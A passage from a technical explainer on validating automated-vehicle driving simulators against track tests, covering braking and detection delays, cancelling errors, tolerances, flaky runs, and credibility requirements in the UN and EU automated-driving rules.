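where σᵥ is the spread between versions and σᵣ the spread between exact repeats. If these are 2 m and 1 m, running 20 versions once each gives a standard error of 0.5 m, while running five versions four times each gives 0.9 m. Most of the budget should therefore go on new versions, with exact repeats in a few cells to measure how much the simulator varies by itself.

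## Checking a simulator against track and road tests

Exact repeats show how consistent a simulator is, but it can give the same wrong result every time. If the simulated brakes respond too quickly, every repeat of a merge may show the test vehicle avoiding a car that the real vehicle would hit. To detect such errors, the tester has to stage some of the same events with the real vehicle on a track.

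### What the simulator has to reproduce

When another car slows or moves over, the automated vehicle's sensors take time to detect it, the software takes time to decide, and the brakes take time to respond and build up force. Tyre grip then limits how hard the vehicle can slow down.

The delays all add to the reaction time in the required-gap formula. When the vehicle ahead brakes hard and loses a speed D, an error of ΔT in the delay changes the required gap by

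$$\Delta s = D\,\Delta T$$

In the example grid, the merging car slows from 100 to 60 km/h, a loss of 11.1 m/s, so an extra 0.2 s of delay adds 2.2 m. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², this moves the boundary from 10.9 to 13.1 m. If the merging car brakes to a stop instead, the same delay adds 5.6 m.

Many simulations skip the sensors and give the driving software the exact positions of other road users, as Liu and colleagues did with Autoware. Suppose the real vehicle's camera takes ten images a second and the software accepts a new object only after it appears in three of them. Detection then takes 0.2 to 0.3 s. The simulation leaves out this delay, so it underestimates the required gap by 2.2 to 3.3 m.

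A simulated camera can restore that delay if its pictures are realistic enough. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London, who works for the simulator vendor rFpro, separates three things that need validating: the environment (weather and light), the scene (objects and how their surfaces reflect) and the sensor itself. In its *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026), TechWorks asks for evidence that a sensor model is credible within the simulator that uses it. A tester who moves a camera model to another simulator should therefore expect to validate it again.

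Software timing is easy to overlook because many simulators can pause the traffic while the driving software finishes a calculation. On the road, if the vehicle's computer takes 0.15 s longer in a busy scene, the required gap grows by 1.7 m. Running a simulation that doesn't pause on a slow office computer causes the opposite error, because the computer adds delays that the real vehicle wouldn't have.

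If the simulation leaves out the 0.47 s that the brakes take to build up force, it underestimates the required gap by about 2.6 m. Load also matters because the European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles allow tests at any permissible load and require the manufacturer to document that the system works at all such loads. Checking a simulator only with a driver on board does not show whether it is accurate for a fully loaded vehicle.

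The effect of an error in braking force grows with the square of the speed the vehicle has to lose, while the effect of an error in delay grows in proportion to that speed. If the real vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² where the simulator assumes 6 m/s², it needs a gap 2.1 m longer when the merging car slows to 60 km/h, and 12.9 m longer when the merging car stops.

The simulator also has to limit the other car's braking to what the road's grip allows, because a scripted car follows its programmed speeds whatever the surface. On a wet road where tyres allow only 2.9 m/s², a test vehicle needs a gap of 8.3 m if it and the merging car both brake at that limit. If the script still makes the merging car brake at 5 m/s², the test vehicle, still limited to 2.9 m/s², needs 17.3 m. At gaps between 8.3 m and 17.3 m, the simulator would then report collisions that can't happen on a real road.

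### Errors that cancel out

A simulator can give the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. Suppose the real vehicle is the idealised one, with a reaction time of 0.75 s and braking of 6 m/s², while the simulated one reacts in 0.55 s and brakes at 5 m/s². These are the required gaps:

| Merging car | Vehicle | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows to 60 km/h | Real | 0.8 m | 6.3 m | 10.9 m |
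| | Simulated | 0.5 m | 6.1 m | 10.7 m |
| Stops | Real | 0.8 m | 8.4 m | 36.9 m |
| | Simulated | 0.5 m | 15.3 m | 44.2 m |

When the merging car slows to 60 km/h, the simulated and real boundaries agree to within 0.4 m and all nine cells have the same result. A tester who ran only this case would miss the simulator's error when the merging car brakes to a standstill. If the car merges 15 m ahead and brakes at 5 m/s², the simulator shows a collision that the real vehicle avoids with 6.6 m to spare.

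That simulator is too pessimistic for full stops, but it would be too optimistic if it reacted 0.2 s too slowly and braked 1 m/s² too hard. Its boundary for a full stop at 8 m/s² would then be 33.3 m instead of 36.9 m, so a merge at 35 m would pass in simulation but end in a collision on the road.

Recordings of when the test vehicle started braking, and how hard, would reveal both errors in a single run.

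### The validation procedure

The tester should select cells on both sides of the boundary that the simulator predicts, plus a few mild ones. For the example grid, these could be merges at 10, 12.5 and 15 m with braking at 8 m/s², at 5 and 7.5 m with braking at 5 m/s², and at 25 m with braking at 2 m/s². The selection should also include at least one full stop if the simulator will be used for full stops. Some cells should stay hidden from the engineers who tune the simulator, because agreement on cells used for tuning partly results from the tuning itself.

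Several of these cells may end in a collision, so the track crew needs a soft target on a moving platform. The European Commission's rules allow such targets if they have the characteristics relevant to the vehicle's sensors.

The tester runs the same cells on the track and in simulation. The platform won't follow its instructions perfectly. If it merges at 14.2 m instead of 15 m and the simulation uses 15 m, the comparison starts with a 0.8 m error that the simulator didn't cause. The tester should feed the platform's measured motion into the simulation to avoid this. Repeating some cells on the track shows how much the real vehicle's behavior varies from run to run.

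The most useful figures for comparing simulated and measured trajectories are when braking starts, the deceleration over time, the smallest gap and any impact speed. An average error over the whole recording can be misleading. If the simulated and measured gaps match for eight seconds and then differ by 2.2 m for two seconds, the average error is only 0.44 m, even though the 2.2 m difference decides whether the cars touch.

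When simulator and track verdicts are compared, the dangerous mismatch is a simulated pass with a collision on the track. The opposite, a simulated collision with a pass on the track, wastes engineering time and may lead to an overcautious vehicle. If nine cells show no dangerous mismatch, the true share of such mismatches could still be as high as 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, even if the cells were a random sample.

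**State the tolerances.** The tester should choose these before seeing the track results, and in units that relate to the verdict. Suppose the simulator's delay is accurate to 0.1 s, its braking to 0.5 m/s² and the merging distance to 0.3 m. For the merge at 8 m/s², these are worth up to 1.1, 0.9 and 0.3 m. If the errors are independent, they combine as

$$u = \sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2+u_3^2}$$

which gives 1.5 m. If they could all point the same way, the safer figure is their sum, 2.3 m.

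A simulated pass should count only if the remaining gap is larger than this tolerance. When a car merges at 15 m, the idealised vehicle avoids it by 4.1 m, a clear pass. At 12.5 m it has 1.6 m left, which passes under the first tolerance but not the second. At 11.25 m it has 0.3 m left, so only a track test can decide whether it passes. For a full stop, the same errors in delay, braking and distance combine to 6.5 m, over four times as much.

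A claim about a simulator's accuracy should cover only the range validated. For example, it might cover merges at 100 km/h, 10 to 25 m ahead, with braking of 2 to 8 m/s² down to 60 km/h, on dry asphalt, with a stated load and software version. Each condition is included because changing it could change the simulator's error. Results for 120 km/h or for a full stop are predictions that still need checking.

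### Why mild cells say little about the boundary

In the mildest cell of the example grid, a car merges 25 m ahead and brakes at 2 m/s². The idealised vehicle reacts in 0.75 s, but a vehicle with the same brakes and a reaction time of 4 s would also avoid the collision. If the vehicle passes this test both on the track and in the simulator, the tester learns only that the simulated reaction time isn't far too long.

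The cells next to the boundary are far more informative. At 8 m/s², this vehicle collides from 10.625 m but avoids a collision from 11.25 m. If the braking force is known, only reaction times between about 0.72 and 0.78 s would produce both results.

Comparing the smallest gaps helps only somewhat with the mild cells. An extra 0.2 s of delay changes the smallest gap by 2.2 m when the merging car brakes at 8 m/s², but by only 0.5 m when it brakes at 2 m/s². An ordinary error in measuring the distance could hide much of that 0.5 m change.

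Mild events may also fail to test the parts of the vehicle that matter in an emergency. A vehicle that slows at 2 m/s² hasn't reached the limit of its tyres, and its emergency-braking software may never have intervened. A simulator could therefore model gentle braking perfectly without having a usable model of an emergency stop.

Mild cells are still useful because they are cheap and safe to run, and a disagreement between the simulator and a real test in these cells strongly suggests a basic error, such as a sensor in the wrong position. But they can't be the main evidence for results near a collision.

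### Tracks, second simulators and repeated runs

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether simulated failures carry over to the track. They searched a simulation for dangerous encounters between Apollo and a crossing pedestrian, then staged a selection with a real car. Some of the simulated failures didn't recur. A search can therefore narrow down which events to stage, but the failures it finds need confirming like any other simulated result.

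When a track isn't available, a second simulator is a cheaper check. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2021) ran the same tests of a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Cars and pedestrians moved differently in the two simulators, and different runs violated the safety criteria. The researchers recommend using more than one simulator. If two simulators disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both may share a mistake, such as brakes that reach full force instantly.

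Repeated runs of one simulator can also disagree. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2024) reports that this is common. When Li and colleagues repeated simulator runs without changing anything, about one in 20 collision verdicts changed, even before any comparison with a track.

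Part of this variation is real, and a good simulator should reproduce it. Suppose the driving software checks its sensors every 0.1 s. The merging car may start braking just before a check or just after one, so the delay varies by up to 0.1 s and the required gap by up to 1.1 m. If the required gap ranges from 10.9 to 12.0 m, a merge at 11.5 m ends in a collision in a little under half of all runs, both on the track and in simulation.

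Comparing one track run with one simulated run makes little sense in such a cell. If the probability of a collision is p in both, the two verdicts differ with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is one half when p is one half, even if the simulator is perfect. Comparing the shares of collisions takes many runs. With ten runs on each side and a true share of one half, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is about 44 percentage points either way. Brake onset and the smallest gap are better measures here, because they vary by a known amount and every run contributes a value.

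Ten identical passes don't prove that a cell is stable either. If 5 per cent of runs end in a collision, there is a 60 per cent chance that all ten repeats will pass.

### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN vehicle forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems under different treaties. The global technical regulation, now GTR 26, is a common text that countries are expected to incorporate into their own law. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals.

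Neither regulation took effect everywhere with the vote. Countries must first start their own procedures for adopting the global regulation, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), and a country that can't adopt it has to explain why in writing. The United Nations (2026) circulated Regulation 185 on 30 July as a draft that becomes binding unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. It can therefore take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News expected this to happen one month after the vote.

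The rules are based on the safety case, which manufacturers support with simulation, track tests and road tests. Simulated merges can serve as evidence that the vehicle avoids preventable collisions only if there is further evidence that the simulator reproduces such merges accurately. The rules' term for this is credibility, and it applies to the whole toolchain, meaning all the linked software and models that produce a result.

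According to London, the draft requires manufacturers to describe each toolchain's scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft sets no accuracy threshold. The required quality depends on the risk, and London suggests that a fixed threshold would be impractical because a simulator's accuracy depends heavily on its configuration. ASAM has a group working on standard measures of simulation quality.

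Leaving out a threshold is reasonable because a 1 m error can be harmless in one cell but decide the outcome in another. However, the assessor then has to judge whether a stated error is small enough for the claim that relies on it.

#### The amendment on toolchain limitations

A late amendment, dated 10 June 2026, made part of this explicit. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it adds paragraph 5.2.1.8.1, which requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A month earlier, the working party on automated vehicles had noticed that the drafters had left out an agreed working paper, a carmakers' proposal on retaining simulation-validation data, and had prepared revisions to correct the omission. The new paragraph may have come from that proposal.

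The amendment is part of the global regulation. The session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces lists it among the documents the parties adopted on 24 June.

It is less clear whether Regulation 185 contains a paragraph on toolchain limitations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) lists changes to numbering, fallback requirements and data recording, but no new paragraph on this subject. The final version may still contain one, because Regulation 185 and the global regulation are meant to have the same technical requirements. Chapter numbers in Regulation 185 are two higher than in the global regulation, so an assessor should look for the matching paragraph at 7.2.1.8.1.

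#### Combined evidence and confirmatory tests

Regulation 185 also requires the assessor to check that virtual, track and road tests together provide enough coverage to support the safety case, according to the paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, interprets this to mean that one kind of test can fill gaps left by another.

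That is sensible, but it could hide a serious weakness. Suppose a manufacturer runs the mild cells on a track and all the severe ones in simulation. The combined coverage looks complete, but no severe event has a track result to compare with the simulated one, so there is no evidence that the simulator is accurate for the events that matter most. The assessor should require some cells near the boundary to be run both on the track and in simulation.

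Confirmatory tests are the assessor's own check on the manufacturer's evidence. The June amendment clarified that the global regulation's detailed provisions for confirmatory track tests apply when someone conducts or requires such a test, which suggests that not every assessment will include one. Drafting proposals for the official guidance discuss how to choose the tests, and one, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the assessor vary the starting conditions and parameter ranges as long as the variations suit the toolchain's limits and allow comparison with the manufacturer's results.

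Another proposal would let the assessor run confirmatory tests in simulation, within the toolchain's scope and capability. This can catch selective reporting, because the assessor can ask for a merge at 11.5 m when the manufacturer has reported only 10 and 15 m. The tests can't reveal an error in the simulator itself, such as brakes that respond 0.2 s too quickly, because the assessor's results would contain the same error.

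The forum received a version of the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. The forum also plans further work on the rules themselves. An October paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) identifies credibility and testing provisions that the first version left out or that need more thought.

The value of this documentation depends on who checks it. Consumer Reports (2026) warned that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise", particularly in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The warning applies especially to simulators, because the same company may build the simulator, choose the validation cells and judge the agreement. Even a company acting in good faith could easily miss the cancelling errors in the earlier table.

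### What the EU rules add

Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, manufacturers can use simulation, track tests and road tests, but approval cannot be based on simulation alone. The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests, choose the parameter combinations and record them so that others can repeat the tests. The March 2026 amendment didn't change these requirements.

Two of the witnessed track tests resemble the events in the example grid. In one, the lead vehicle brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. In the other, vehicles cut in at different distances, speeds and sideways speeds, some of them while braking. The cut-in set must include both avoidable and unavoidable collisions, so it covers both sides of the boundary between them, where track results are most useful for checking a simulator.

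The lead-braking test would expose the cancelling errors described earlier, which did not show up in any of the nine cells of the example grid. At 100 km/h with the lead vehicle braking at 6 m/s², the real vehicle needs a gap of 20.8 m to avoid a collision and the simulated one needs 28.1 m. With a 25 m gap, the real vehicle would stop with about 4 m to spare, while the simulator would show a collision.

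The test report has a section for reviewing the manufacturer's tools and their credibility, and it sets each physical test result beside the manufacturer's own documentation. An authority can use that comparison as a small validation experiment if it asks the manufacturer to submit the simulated result before the track test, so that nobody can adjust the simulator afterwards. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has also written technical guidance on assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains.

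Regulators are also considering simulation for other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that most participants at a May 2026 workshop wanted to start from the text of the automated driving rules, and that the group held that virtual tests should remain an alternative to physical ones. They still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

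### Questions for an assessor

- Which claims in the safety case depend on simulation, and how close to a collision are the runs that support them?
- Which track tests lie near the predicted boundary, and did any of them end in contact with a soft target?
- Did the engineers who tuned the simulator know the results of the validation cells beforehand?
- Did the simulation use the target's measured motion, or the values in the test plan?
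- How large are the errors in brake onset, braking force and detection time when the manufacturer reports them separately?
- Who set the tolerances, when, and how many metres of required gap are they worth in the most severe cell?
- How often does the verdict change when the manufacturer repeats a run with nothing altered, on the track and in simulation?
- Do the documented limits cover the speeds, final speeds, loads, road surfaces and weather in the safety case?
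- Has the driving software, the sensor model or the simulator changed since the validation, and which cells did the manufacturer run again?
- Can the assessor choose a new cell near the boundary, receive the simulated prediction in writing and then watch the real vehicle drive it?
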